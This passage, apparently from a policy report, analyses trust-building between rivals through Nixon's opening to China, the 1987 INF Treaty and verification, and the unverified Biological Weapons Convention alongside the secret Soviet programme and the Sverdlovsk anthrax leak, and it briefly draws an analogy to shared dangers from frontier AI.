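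Nixon had called for a new approach to China in a 1967 magazine article, and he ordered a policy review within weeks of taking office. He wanted Chinese help in ending the Vietnam War on favourable terms, and he hoped the prospect of Chinese–American friendship would make Moscow more accommodating, particularly over nuclear arms. But American officials in early 1969 expected no benefits in the foreseeable future, according to *Nixon's Opening to China*, an E-International Relations essay which argues that historians have overemphasised the strategic triangle between the United States, China and the Soviet Union.

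The hope about Moscow was easier to fulfil because China only had to be seen talking to the United States, whereas helping over Vietnam meant putting pressure on an ally. Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, predicted in October 1971 that Beijing would be "helpful, within limits". But when Washington asked China to help prevent the possible execution of American prisoners in North Vietnam, China replied that its position was "total non-interference". The State Department's Office of the Historian concludes in its guide to the declassified record that Kissinger's efforts to have China influence Hanoi had little effect. The hope of Chinese help over Vietnam was therefore part of the reason the talks began and continued, even though little help came.

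### Signals from 1969 to 1971

The first American signals concerned trade and travel. In July 1969 the State Department allowed some categories of American travel to China and let tourists bring home up to $100 worth of Chinese goods. It lifted the limit on tourist purchases in December, and over the next eighteen months the government relaxed its rules on passports, shipping and exports. The United States gave up little by taking these steps. According to an official memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the last passport restriction had "little practical effect" even before its removal.

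Later steps would have carried more political risk. White House papers in the CIA's *U.S. China Policy* (1969), a file that runs to June 1971, show that officials expected no large increase in trade but wanted to show that the American desire for better relations was genuine. They also warned that the whole package might cause a crisis with Taiwan, a risk that made it a more convincing signal. Kissinger divided the package into three groups of steps and proposed to assess Chinese, Taiwanese and Soviet reactions after each group. This was close to Osgood's scheme of small steps, though Osgood would have continued for a while even without a response.

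The naval signal was a smaller concession than it looked. American destroyers had patrolled the Taiwan Strait since 1950, and Nixon ended the regular patrol in autumn 1969. Kissinger presented this to Beijing, through Pakistan, as a concession. But in a memorandum of 21 November, *Warsaw Talks and Taiwan Strait Patrol* (1969), now in the CIA's reading room, his staff member John Holdridge wrote that the State Department wanted "to make some political capital out of a decision taken on budgetary grounds". He called the idea gimmickry but recommended it anyway. Meanwhile, the navy was routing about fifteen other ships a month through the strait to reassure Chiang.

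Washington ended the patrol to save money, so the move was poor evidence of good intentions, as Khrushchev's halt to bomber production had been. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, nonetheless advised Mao to pay attention to Nixon's and Kissinger's inclinations, and China released two American sailors it had held since February. The Chinese leaders may have overrated the gesture. They may also have learned more from Washington's effort to tell them about it than from the movement of two ships.

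In December 1969 the American ambassador to Poland, Walter Stoessel, cornered a Chinese embassy interpreter at a reception in Warsaw and said he wanted to talk. Formal meetings followed on 20 January and 20 February 1970, and at the second the Chinese invited an American envoy to Beijing. China cancelled the next meetings after American troops invaded Cambodia. Contact resumed that autumn through Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, and in December Zhou sent word through him that a special envoy from Nixon would be welcome.

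The best-known signal came in April 1971, when China invited the American table tennis team to visit. A former State Department official quoted in ADST's *Ping Pong Diplomacy, April 1971* (2016), a collection of diplomats' recollections, called it "the culmination of quite a bit of diplomacy", much of it unknown at the time. The visit let both governments show their publics friendly contact before committing to political contact. Nixon announced further trade measures on 14 April, and on 27 April a message from Zhou arrived proposing a visit by Kissinger, Secretary of State William Rogers or the president himself. Kissinger secretly visited Beijing from 9 to 11 July, and Nixon then announced that he would go too.

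The most persuasive signals were private. Before Kissinger's first trip, American officials had begun telling Beijing about their arms control talks with Moscow. During Nixon's visit in February 1972, Kissinger also gave the Chinese a top secret briefing on the Soviet forces facing them, as Burr (2003) describes in *Nixon's Trip to China*. The marshal who received it was one of the four marshals who had advised Mao in 1969, according to the National Security Archive (2004). A leak would have embarrassed Nixon with Moscow three months before his summit there. But the briefing also served the American interest in keeping China worried about the Soviet Union. By early 1971, the Office of the Historian writes, the United States was trying to exaggerate the Soviet threat to China to encourage rapprochement.

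### Two positions in one communiqué

Nixon's visit ended with the Shanghai Communiqué of February 1972. By Kissinger's account, Zhou rejected a conventional draft that recorded points of agreement and hid the rest in vague language, and proposed that each side set out its own views. The *Joint Communique between the United States and China* (UMD Digital Archive, 1972) therefore contains separate Chinese and American statements on the main disputes.

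In its statement on Taiwan, China called the island one of its provinces and its "liberation" an internal matter, and said that all American forces had to leave. In its own statement, the United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the strait maintained that there was one China and that Taiwan was part of it. It did not challenge that position, but it did not endorse it either. The United States also reaffirmed its interest in a peaceful settlement and said that its ultimate objective was to withdraw its forces, which it would reduce as tension in the area diminished.

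Neither government had to retract anything, and each could point its critics to its own paragraph of the communiqué. The American wording still moved somewhat toward Beijing's position. In private, Nixon told Zhou that two-thirds of the American forces on Taiwan were there because of the Vietnam War and could leave once it ended, which gave China a reason to want the war to end. Zhou told Nixon that China had let the Taiwan question wait for 22 years and could "still afford to let it wait there for a time". The arrangement depended on this patience. Neither side had accepted a deadline or given up its claim, so a later leader could reopen the dispute without breaking the agreement.

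The two governments did agree to oppose any attempt by another country to dominate the Asia-Pacific region. They clearly meant the Soviet Union, though they did not name it.

### Secrecy and a president of the right

Until July 1971 the State Department, the Defense Department and the CIA helped write studies of China policy without knowing that the White House was seeking direct contact. Secrecy kept opponents from organising before there was anything to show them. It also let Kissinger go further than Nixon could in public. Transcripts published by the National Security Archive (2002) show him telling Zhou that the United States was not advocating "two Chinas" or "one China, one Taiwan", contrary to the impression his memoirs give. Such promises did not bind later presidents, but Beijing could have damaged Nixon by publishing them, which made them more credible than ordinary private assurances.

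The secrecy strained Washington's relations with its allies. According to the National Security Archive, Japan had expected Washington to coordinate any change of China policy with it but received no advance notice, and the surprise helped sour relations for years. In Taipei, the Taiwan Review's *Shock value and after* (1972) described Nixon's trip as the visit of "an old friend and anti-Communist warrior" to the enemy's lair.

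That reputation protected Nixon at home. In their conversation of 21 February 1972, published by the USC US-China Institute, Mao told him, "I like rightists", and Nixon replied that in America the right could do what the left only talked about. Mao had even less reason to fear being called soft, because he had ordered the fight against "revisionism" himself. Still, as the table tennis team toured China, Nixon complained to an aide that the initiative did not help him with ordinary voters, according to the USC US-China Institute's *Getting to Know You*. This case cannot show that a president of the left would have failed. Experiments on hawkish leaders and concessions are better suited to testing that. Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, established full relations in 1979, but only after Nixon had taken the first political risk.

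### Shared enemy or changed beliefs

One explanation of the rapprochement is that a shared enemy changed what each state stood to gain, which the trust model represents as a change in the payoffs. The other is that the signals changed what each state believed about its rival's intentions, which the model represents as a change in p, the probability that the rival will cooperate.

Suppose that before 1969 a government's payoffs were R = 3, T = 4, P = 1 and S = −3. Because T is greater than R, no amount of trust makes cooperation worthwhile. A shared enemy makes a cooperative partner more valuable, raising R to 5, and makes harming that partner less attractive, lowering T to 2. The trust threshold becomes 4/7, or about 0.57. If the enemy then disappears and the payoffs return to their old values, cooperation stops being worthwhile even if the government now trusts its partner. If instead R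 was always 3 and T always 2, the threshold was 0.8 throughout. Signals that raised p above 0.8 would have been enough to make cooperation worthwhile, and it would remain so after the enemy disappeared.

The timing suggests that the Soviet threat and American signals together brought China's leaders towards Washington. They moved only after the Soviet danger had become acute, but that danger was not enough on its own. In August 1969 Nixon told his advisers that the United States would not join Moscow in "ganging up" on China. He did not say so publicly, and in September Mao and Zhou took his silence to mean that Washington supported the Soviet Union and was waiting to join a war late, on the winning side. The two countries already had a common interest, but Mao and Zhou could not see it until the American signals of October and November. The Soviet threat alone also does not easily explain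 the interruption over Cambodia.

On the other hand, the early signals required so little of the side sending them that they would probably have failed without the Soviet threat. Kissinger's beliefs seem to have changed little. On the eve of the 1972 trip, he told Nixon that the Chinese were "just as dangerous" as the Russians, and more dangerous over the long term. He was willing to cooperate with a government he still expected to become a serious opponent, as the shared-enemy explanation predicts.

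The Soviet collapse in 1991 does not clearly separate the two explanations, because other events overlapped with it. China had made peace with Moscow in May 1989, and weeks later its army killed protesters in Beijing, which led to American sanctions. In 1995 and 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. The two states had postponed their dispute over Taiwan, but it became dangerous again once neither needed the other against Moscow. Trade between them kept growing and partly replaced the benefit of cooperating against Moscow, but it has not prevented them from becoming rivals again.

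A dangerous technology resembles the Soviet Union in some ways. If a criminal group could use AI to attack both countries, or if an AI system escaped its developers' control and spread, each government would be safer if the other had good defences. Warnings about such threats could serve the same purpose as Kissinger's briefing in 1972.

But Washington could want China to be strong enough to resist a Soviet attack, because the threat came from a third state. With frontier AI, the rival's own laboratories may produce the danger, and helping them could make it worse. The leading state also stands to gain military and economic advantages, which keeps T high. A government could value its rival's help against accidents and still try to get ahead of that rival. The danger is also easier to dispute than Soviet divisions on a border, and a government may suspect its rival of exaggerating it, as Beijing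 would have had reason to do in 1971. A shared technological danger is therefore likely to support narrower cooperation than a shared enemy did, unless a serious incident makes the threat clear to both governments.

### Scores for 1969–1972

| Condition or outcome | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation to change | Strong | Both leaders sought contact and kept returning to it |
| Awareness of costs | Moderate | The most pressing costs came from conflicts with Moscow and in Vietnam |
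| Evidence of good faith | Moderate | Early signals were cheap, but later private ones carried risks |
| Perceived gains | Strong | Each wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union |
| Talks take place | Yes | They rose from ambassadors to heads of government |
| Talks survive a shock | Yes | They resumed after Cambodia and continued through the bombing of North Vietnam |
| Procedure works in use | Yes | Private channels carried warnings, complaints and apologies |
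| State limits its conduct | Partial | The United States ended the patrol but kept arming Taiwan |
| Officials see the rival differently | Mixed | Contact became normal, but Kissinger still saw a long-term danger |

In the spring and summer of 1972 American aircraft bombed targets near the Chinese border, and China protested strongly. Kissinger's office sent Chinese diplomats in New York notes apologising for some of the incidents, and talks in Beijing went ahead that June. In the communiqué of February 1973, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (1973), the two governments agreed to open liaison offices in each other's capitals, although they had not settled the status of Taiwan and would not establish full diplomatic relations for another six years.

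## Reagan, Gorbachev and the missile treaty of 1987

In late 1983 the United States began deploying new nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and the Soviet Union walked out of arms control talks. Four years later the two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Unlike Nixon and Mao, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had no common enemy to bring them together. After Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, American officials had to decide whether he meant what he said. He gave them a long series of acts to judge by, which makes the case a good test of evidence of good faith.

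Reagan expected little from Gorbachev at first. In an internal memorandum, he described him as "totally dedicated to traditional Soviet goals" (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016, *Trust or verification?*). Some of Reagan's officials assumed that a communist government would always cheat, and treated even a record of compliance as a disguise.

### Offers that Washington dismissed

Gorbachev's first arms control initiative was to stop Soviet nuclear tests. The halt began on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and he invited the United States to join it. Time magazine reported that the Reagan administration dismissed the idea as a propaganda ploy. Gorbachev extended the halt several times, the last time until 1 January 1987. FBIS, the American government service that monitored foreign media, thought the last extension was aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in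 Western Europe and the United States (FBIS 1986).

American officials had grounds to distrust the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests. Moscow had abandoned an earlier one in 1961, and a government can stop testing for a year, win praise for it and then resume without losing much. But the administration also wanted to go on testing. A State Department spokesman said a moratorium was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of what officials believed about Gorbachev, since they might have refused the same offer from a government they trusted.

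In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the year 2000. Many American officials derided the proposal, but documents published by the National Security Archive indicate that Reagan welcomed it. The officials were right to be unimpressed by it as a signal, because a leader can make a proposal without giving anything up.

The administration did take notice when Gorbachev wrote to Reagan on 5 December 1985 that, if the United States joined the test halt, American inspectors could come to the Soviet Union to resolve questions about cheating. The wording was vague, but the offer departed from decades of Soviet resistance to foreign inspectors. In 1963 Khrushchev had refused to allow more than three inspections a year.

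### Inspectors and seismometers

Gorbachev first acted on inspection in 1986, when he told Oleg Grinevsky, his negotiator at a Stockholm conference on reducing the risk of war in Europe, to accept on-site inspections. The General Staff, the Ministry of Defence and the KGB all opposed them. Wheeler and colleagues report that the chief of the General Staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, repeatedly accused Grinevsky of "state treason" in Politburo meetings. Historians can see from these quarrels that the concession was politically difficult, but American officials at the time could not watch the Politburo argue and had to judge Gorbachev by the inspections themselves.

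Scientists arranged another kind of access that summer. Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet fusion physicist close to Gorbachev, had suggested in 1985 that private donors pay for a laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, the American physicist Thomas Cochran proposed that Soviets and Americans jointly run seismic stations around both countries' main test sites. Cochran worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group with no official standing. Velikhov got his government's approval over a weekend and signed an agreement with the group. Berger, Brune and colleagues recorded in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* that American researchers set up the first of three stations near the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan on 9 July.

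The project worked on how to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, a technical problem that had helped to defeat a full test ban in 1963. An explosion can stand out more clearly at higher frequencies than seismologists normally used to study earthquakes. In 1979 a Norwegian array had used these frequencies to pick out a half-kiloton test in Kazakhstan, although waves from a distant earthquake were arriving at about the same time. The team in Kazakhstan therefore chose seismometers that could record higher frequencies and put them in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. The team also used nearby chemical explosions to measure how well the rock under the test site carried seismic waves.

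In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) say the Soviet display of openness had a dramatic effect on the House. All three took part in these contacts and have an interest in the claim. Even by their account, supporters of a halt needed six more years to win over the Senate, and by then the Soviet Union no longer existed. The stations showed that Moscow would let foreigners place instruments near one of its most secret sites, but they did not change Reagan's policy on testing.

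In 1987 Velikhov took American visitors, including three members of the House, to an unfinished radar station near Krasnoyarsk. The United States had complained that the station violated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The visitors concluded that it was meant to give early warning of an attack and was unsuited to directing a missile defence. Its location still broke the treaty, and showing it to American legislators would have been a risky way to deceive them. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation two years later, and the government began to demolish the station.

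The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has made the fullest case, in *Unarmed Forces*, that such contacts changed Soviet policy. He studied networks of scientists and physicians from Khrushchev's time to Boris Yeltsin's first years in power, and traced their ideas in Soviet decisions on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces. He argued that outsiders struggled to be heard because power in Moscow was so concentrated, but that someone who reached the leader could influence policy quickly. Velikhov had that access, and he belonged to a committee of Soviet scientists whose studies, led by the physicist Roald Sagdeev, advised against copying Reagan's planned missile shield and recommended cheaper countermeasures. If countermeasures would work, Moscow had less reason to let the shield block other agreements.

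It is harder to show that the scientists changed Gorbachev's mind. He chose which advisers to listen to, and may have chosen people who favoured what he already wanted. But the seismic project also needed people to design it, pay for it and supply the equipment, and Gorbachev could not have ordered American seismologists to come. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, a set of conference slides by Evangelista (2023), includes failures and partial successes as well as successes, which is a caution for anyone who hopes for similar results from unofficial dialogues on AI.

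### Untying the package

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985 and in Reykjavik in October 1986. At Reykjavik they came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons, but they could not agree on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's proposed missile defence system. Gorbachev had tied intermediate-range missiles, long-range weapons and missile defence together, so the disagreement about SDI also blocked a deal on the other two.

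On 26 February 1987 the Politburo decided to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) includes a memorandum that Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote the day before. Yakovlev argued that the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened Reagan, and that Moscow needed a major new initiative to get any agreement before he left office. He also warned that the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear tests, which would damage its image in Europe, and that a bold announcement would limit the damage. The first new test took place on the day the Politburo met. A hostile government could have acted for the same reasons, so the decision to negotiate separately was not strong evidence of good intentions.

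Gorbachev's later concessions are harder to explain as publicity. In April he told Secretary of State George Shultz that the treaty could cover shorter-range missiles too, and offered more thorough verification than the Americans were ready for. Soviet officers criticised him heavily for eventually giving up 239 new SS-23 missiles, which by the Soviet account had a range of only 400 kilometres, too short for the treaty to cover. By July, according to a treaty history published by FAS, Moscow had agreed in principle to exchange data, let inspectors watch missiles being destroyed, and open missile facilities to them. The two sides had almost swapped their 1963 positions on verification. During talks on long-range weapons that December, the American negotiator Paul Nitze rejected Akhromeyev's offer to let inspectors count the bombs on each bomber.

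Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 889 intermediate-range and 957 shorter-range missiles, 1,846 in all. The United States destroyed 677 intermediate-range and 169 shorter-range missiles, 846 in all. American inspectors observed every Soviet elimination, according to a history on the FAS website. Lajoie writes in *The INF Treaty* that his inspectors had full access to the first missile and measured it in its open canister until they were satisfied that it was an SS-20. Neither side had to destroy the warheads, because the American government thought checking this would be too intrusive.

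The treaty was a smaller sacrifice for the Soviet Union than the missile numbers suggest, because it removed American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory very quickly and that Soviet leaders considered especially dangerous. The Soviet military therefore supported the treaty as a whole, though many officers objected to including the shorter-range weapons. Western critics, including Nixon and Kissinger, complained that the treaty would remove nuclear weapons from Europe but leave the Soviet advantage in conventional forces.

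Gorbachev addressed that complaint at the United Nations on 7 December 1988. He announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 men within two years and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and he asked for nothing in return.

### Why the later moves were better evidence

The signalling model helps explain why American officials could reasonably dismiss the test halt but believe the troop cuts. Suppose that in 1985 an American official thought there was a 20% chance that Gorbachev was trustworthy. If 90% of trustworthy governments and 80% of untrustworthy ones would declare a test halt, the halt should raise the official's estimate only to 22%.

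Now suppose that a trustworthy government is four times as likely as an untrustworthy one to accept intrusive inspections. Accepting them raises the belief that a government is trustworthy to 0.53. If the same ratio holds for withdrawing tank divisions, doing that as well raises it to 0.82, just above the trust threshold of 0.8 in the earlier example. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented.

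A government planning to attack Western Europe would have needed those tank divisions near the border, while one concerned only with defence could manage without them. Inspectors might also have exposed preparations for war. The remaining Soviet nuclear weapons made withdrawal safe for a peaceful government, but an aggressive one would still have lost much of its means of attack. Some scholars dismiss the Soviet concessions because of that safety, but a costly signal only has to be a step that a government with bad intentions would be unwilling to take.

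Officials who expect secret cheating can find none of this reassuring. They think an untrustworthy government would comply in public as readily as a trustworthy one, so they learn nothing from its compliance. The arms control scholar Allan Krass, whom Wheeler and colleagues quote, concluded in 1985 that under such assumptions verification would only lead to demands for more verification.

### Economic decline

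A rival's concessions may also reveal little about its intentions when it is short of money. On 24 November 1987 Robert Gates, then deputy director of the CIA, wrote that Gorbachev's reforms were only a "breathing space" before a further increase in Soviet power. If he was right, a hostile government short of money would cut weapons as willingly as a peaceful one. The Soviet missile force had grown about tenfold in the years after an earlier thaw, in 1963. Gates also predicted that Gorbachev would accept only cuts that protected existing Soviet advantages, but the withdrawal of tank divisions, announced about a year later, contradicted this.

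The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth agreed that economic weakness drove Soviet policy, but thought this weakness produced a real retreat. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2001), they argued that the Soviet economy had been falling behind since the 1970s while carrying a much heavier military burden than the American economy did. It was also largely cut off from the international production networks that advanced industries increasingly depended on. Soviet conservatives could see these problems too, so a different leader might well have made the same retreat.

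The Politburo's decision of February 1987 fits this account. Everyone present spoke in favour of untying the package, including the defence minister and Yegor Ligachev, who later criticised the concessions. But Gorbachev and his closest colleagues had probably decided before the meeting, so the others may have agreed more out of discipline than conviction.

Economic decline explains why a Soviet leader in the 1980s would want a cheaper foreign policy, and the fall in oil prices in 1986 made this more urgent. It explains the exact timing less well, because the economy was already in trouble in 1983, when Soviet negotiators walked out. It also doesn't easily explain the inspections, which saved no money themselves, although Moscow may have needed them to get a treaty.

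Wheeler and colleagues accept that Gorbachev could not have won support at home without the economic pressure, but they deny that it determined his choices. They point out that his closest rivals for the leadership in 1985, Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, would probably have been more confrontational. Gorbachev also recognised, as another leader under the same economic pressure might not have, that Soviet forces gave the West real reasons for fear. Before Reykjavik he told colleagues that nothing would come of proposals that weakened American security.

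Many Americans credit Reagan's military build-up with forcing Moscow to give way. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, notes that Gorbachev and two of his senior advisers denied that American military power had intimidated them. They would have been reluctant to admit it, so their denials do not settle the question.

### Reassurance and personal trust

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) applies Kydd's theory of costly signals to Gorbachev. It finds that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Kydd's later book treats the INF Treaty as the first important costly signal. That view fits the change in American opinion fairly well. Officials dismissed the Soviet test halt in 1985, but in May 1988, after the treaty, Reagan stood in Red Square and took back his description of the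 Soviet Union as an "evil empire".

But some American officials had begun to change their minds about Gorbachev before the treaty. In December 1986 he released the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov from internal exile, and Shultz later wrote that this impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest sceptics. Kydd's model can include such acts, but in that case the first useful evidence came from Soviet domestic policy rather than the treaty. The model also begins with governments whose intentions are fixed, so it does not explain why a Soviet leader wanted to reassure the United States.

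Wheeler and colleagues argue that Gorbachev took these risks because he had come to trust Reagan personally. After Reykjavik he told the veteran Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin that he could work with Reagan. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev recalled that Gorbachev never again spoke about Reagan in private as he had before. Much as Osgood had recommended, Gorbachev kept making concessions although the Americans offered nothing equivalent. But the Americans did not exploit his concessions. Abraham Sofaer, Shultz's legal adviser, said the administration did not try to undermine the Soviet system, kept negotiating despite other disputes, and did not gloat in public.

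Much of the evidence for personal trust comes from later recollections, which don't always match the records. In his memoirs Gorbachev called his April 1987 meeting with Shultz a milestone, but two days after it he told the Politburo that the conversation had been "good but empty". According to the National Security Archive, the proposals at Reykjavik would have required "an exceptional level of trust" that neither side had yet developed.

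Personal trust would help to explain why the largest concessions came after Reykjavik. It explains the Stockholm inspections less well, because Gorbachev had met Reagan only once by then. Yakovlev's memorandum suggests another reason for the timing of the February decision. Yakovlev wanted Moscow to act because Reagan was politically weak and had little time left in office, which would have mattered whether or not Gorbachev trusted Reagan.

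### Leaders and intelligence agencies

In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2013) used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how people judge an adversary's intentions. She covered three cases: British views of Nazi Germany, and American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and during Reagan's second term. She tested whether observers relied on actions that required a sacrifice from the adversary, on changes in military strength, or on different evidence depending on their job and earlier beliefs. The third explanation fitted best. Leaders gave great weight to vivid information, especially their impressions from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies concentrated on the adversary's weapons, which they had the staff and expertise to count.

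Her finding helps explain why Reagan became more hopeful about Gorbachev while Gates remained suspicious. Reagan had spent days talking with Gorbachev, and Gates worked for an agency that had followed Soviet military power for decades. Four days after Gates's memorandum, however, the State Department's own intelligence bureau sent Shultz a more accurate assessment of what Gorbachev wanted, though it also failed to foresee several of his proposals.

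This complicates the signalling model, which predicts that all observers will respond to costly acts and disregard friendly conversation. Reagan seems to have learned a good deal from conversation. Yarhi-Milo did not assess whether leaders or agencies judged more accurately, and a leader who trusts his impressions can be charmed by someone who means harm. Her study also does not explain why Soviet policy changed, because it is about the people observing the Soviet Union.

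Reagan's personal impressions of Gorbachev probably mattered most between the Geneva summit and the spring of 1987. The Soviet Union had then done little that a hostile state would avoid doing, and the impressions gave Reagan a reason to keep talking. By the end of 1988, an official who had never met Gorbachev could have reached a view similar to Reagan's from the Soviet missile and tank reductions alone. Economic pressure made Soviet cutbacks likely, but Gorbachev's understanding of Western fears better explains why he chose concessions that would reassure the West.

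### Scores for 1985–1988

| Condition or outcome | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation to change | Strong in Moscow, moderate in Washington | Gorbachev made most of the concessions |
| Awareness of costs | Strong in Moscow | He saw both the economic burden and the fear that Soviet forces caused |
| Evidence of good faith | Weak in 1985, strong by 1988 | Inspections and troop cuts would have hampered an aggressor |
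| Perceived gains | Strong | Each side removed missiles that threatened the other or its allies |
| Talks take place | Yes | The leaders met five times between 1985 and 1988 |
| Talks survive a shock | Yes | They continued after the failure at Reykjavik and a spy scandal |
| Procedure works in use | Yes | Inspectors watched the Soviet missiles being destroyed |
| State limits its conduct | Yes | Both states gave up an entire class of missile |
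| Officials see the rival differently | Yes for Reagan, mixed for his officials | Gates still expected renewed Soviet expansion |

Washington scores lower on motivation because Reagan wanted an agreement without giving up much for it. He instructed that the December 1987 summit "must in no way complicate" the defence budget or SDI, according to the National Security Archive. He was still willing to keep negotiating when relations became awkward. The Senate urged Shultz not to travel to Moscow in April 1987, when American officials believed that Marine guards at the embassy there had helped Soviet spies. Shultz went anyway, and the guards' confessions later proved to be false and coerced.

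The INF Treaty outlasted both leaders' time in office and the Soviet Union. Its inspections ended in 2001, long after both sides had destroyed the missiles it covered. The United States later accused Russia of building a new missile that the treaty banned, and Russia denied the accusation. The United States withdrew, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

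## The ban on biological weapons and the hidden Soviet programme

Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors watched the Soviet Union destroy the missiles that the treaty banned. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972, included no right to inspect for violations. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention, signed it, and secretly enlarged its biological weapons programme. The case shows that a government can declare its good faith and secretly break an agreement when its rivals cannot check.

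### A treaty without inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and convert its weapons facilities to peaceful work. He did not wait for a treaty or a Soviet response. He also supported a British proposal to ban biological weapons separately from chemical ones.

In 1971 the Soviet government agreed to support a ban, but only if it had no provisions for verification. American and British negotiators accepted this because they thought a ban without Moscow would be worth little. According to Cross (2021), American officials already doubted that the Soviet Union would accept on-site checks, and the American negotiator, James Leonard, called the result a "gentleman's agreement". The United States had also given up its own biological weapons by then, so an unverifiable Soviet promise may have seemed better than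 none. According to the United Nations disarmament office, UNODA, the two superpowers presented separate but identical drafts on 5 August 1971.

The convention bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. An article from the Indian research institute IDSA (2024) points out that this definition, which is based on intent, has kept the ban up to date as science has changed. But inspectors cannot see intent. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

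Signing was therefore weak evidence that a government was trustworthy. If 95% of trustworthy governments and 90% of untrustworthy ones would have signed, a signature should raise the probability that a government is trustworthy from 60% to only 61%.

### The Soviet programme after 1972

Around the time Nixon ended the American programme, the Soviet government decided to build a large one around new biotechnology. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how Soviet scientists tried to genetically engineer bacteria and viruses to be more useful to the military than natural strains. In 1973 the government set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that did research, development and production for the weapons programme. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who later inspected several of its institutes, described Biopreparat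 in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). The programme became by far the largest any country has had, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

Nixon's decision is an awkward case for Osgood's theory of small unilateral steps. The United States announced a real concession and carried it out, and Moscow responded by joining a treaty while secretly building up its own weapons. Osgood had wanted the rival to be able to verify each step where possible, but Soviet officials had no good way to verify this one. They may have thought it was a trick, or they may have believed it and seen a chance to be the only superpower with biological weapons. In the trust model, that chance would raise T, the payoff from exploiting a cooperative rival.

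### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 an anthrax epidemic killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Anthrax mainly affects grazing animals, but people can catch it through the skin or, more rarely, by eating infected meat or breathing in spores. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten or handled contaminated meat. American agencies believed spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city.

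The Soviet account was false, but it impressed some experts. In 1988 two Soviet physicians who had worked on the outbreak presented it in the United States, reporting 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and three of his later co-authors took part in the meetings. They found the physicians' case plausible but thought it needed more evidence, as Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) acknowledge in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*.

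Meselson's early requests to bring independent scientists to Sverdlovsk had failed, and he renewed them in 1986. His team got there in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, and found that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. The team instead started with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government was using to compensate families, and compared it with gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed interviews about 43 of the dead and nine survivors to find out where each had been before falling ill.

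The team then mapped where 66 patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. Sixty of the locations were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

Five victims who lived and worked outside the strip helped to date the release, because they had attended military reserve classes inside it that began on Monday 2 April. According to weather records from the local airport, the wind blew along the strip for most of that day but seldom during the rest of the month. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days after 2 April.

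Contaminated meat would not have produced cases in a line along the wind. Meselson and colleagues concluded that an aerosol of spores had escaped from the laboratory on 2 April. They estimated that the spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram in total. They could not establish what the laboratory had been doing or what caused the release. A later paper, *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, attributes the release to a clogged exhaust filter that someone removed and did not replace.

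Outsiders could detect an atmospheric nuclear test from abroad, but they needed access to Sverdlovsk to show what had happened there. They knew within a year that something had happened, but getting access took thirteen years.

### The defector and the visits

In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist at a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Western intelligence agencies had suspected a Soviet programme for years, but his account was detailed enough for President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher to confront Gorbachev. Gorbachev responded by inviting American and British teams to visit Biopreparat sites.

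The governments spent so long negotiating the details that the institutes had time to clean up and prepare cover stories. When the teams arrived in January 1991, officials at Obolensk cited quarantine rules to keep them out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technicians admitted to working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. The hosts in Leningrad said some milling machines were for grinding salt.

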